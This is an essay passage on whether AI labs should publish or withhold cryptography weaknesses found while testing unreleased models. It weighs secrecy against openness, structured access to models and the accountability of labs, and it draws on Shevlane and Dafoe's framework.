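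On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Until then, it had looked as if governments were keeping the secret. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods. *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report, adds that they have restricted access to the findings and are withholding the dates of discovery for now.

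Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports treating the two sets of discoveries differently. The lattice attack is impractical, and publishing it lets cryptographers look for improvements before the world depends more on the new standards. The unpublished weaknesses affect systems in use today. They lie in the underlying mathematics, so organisations can't patch them in a month and have to replace the systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, but the British timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 even for the highest-priority systems.

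Secrecy has limits here too. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could, and the joint statement notes that American laboratories aren't the only ones. The NSA also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Replacing a system protects only messages sent afterwards.

Warning people of a danger without telling them what it is also causes confusion. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. A hospital with a small computing department might reasonably want to know which of its systems to replace first, but the warnings didn't include that information.

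### The case for openness

Outsiders can check the lattice papers, and Anthropic published computer-verifiable versions of the proofs. But they have to rely on statements from two companies and several government agencies for the unpublished weaknesses. Those statements agree, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't test whether the danger is bigger or smaller than described.

Checking also matters when a system resists attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. People come to trust a system when it survives serious attempts to break it, so they need to know about the attempts that failed. Reports of failed attacks are also fairly safe to publish, although they might help attackers avoid wasted effort.

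Safety research suffers when too few people have access to models. Researchers outside a company may need a model's weights to study why its safeguards fail, and a company that offers only structured access can refuse them or close their accounts. Some misuse is also easier to study when it happens in public. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, counted deepfake models on public websites.

Restrictions can be especially hard on poorer institutions. With open weights, a hospital in Malawi could adapt a diagnostic model to its own patients without paying for each use or sending their records abroad. Structured access might help a hospital that can't afford powerful computers, if somebody else pays and the operator accepts its application. But an approval process that relies on reputation will tend to favour scientists at well-known universities.

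People also have good reason to distrust a company that decides alone who may see its results. It may withhold a result because the result is dangerous, embarrassing or useful to a competitor, and its announcement could be the same in all three cases. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which outsiders need to know to hold the laboratories accountable. Consulting a government helps somewhat, but an intelligence agency has its own reasons for wanting to know about weaknesses that other people don't.

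A better arrangement would let independent experts see everything and publish their conclusions, as the cryptographers did with the lattice results. This would work best if the company didn't choose the experts. The experts could also judge whether a result needs to stay secret at all, and set a date to reconsider. For the unpublished weaknesses, the obvious date is when most organisations have replaced the affected systems, though publication would still help anyone who had kept old messages they couldn't yet read.
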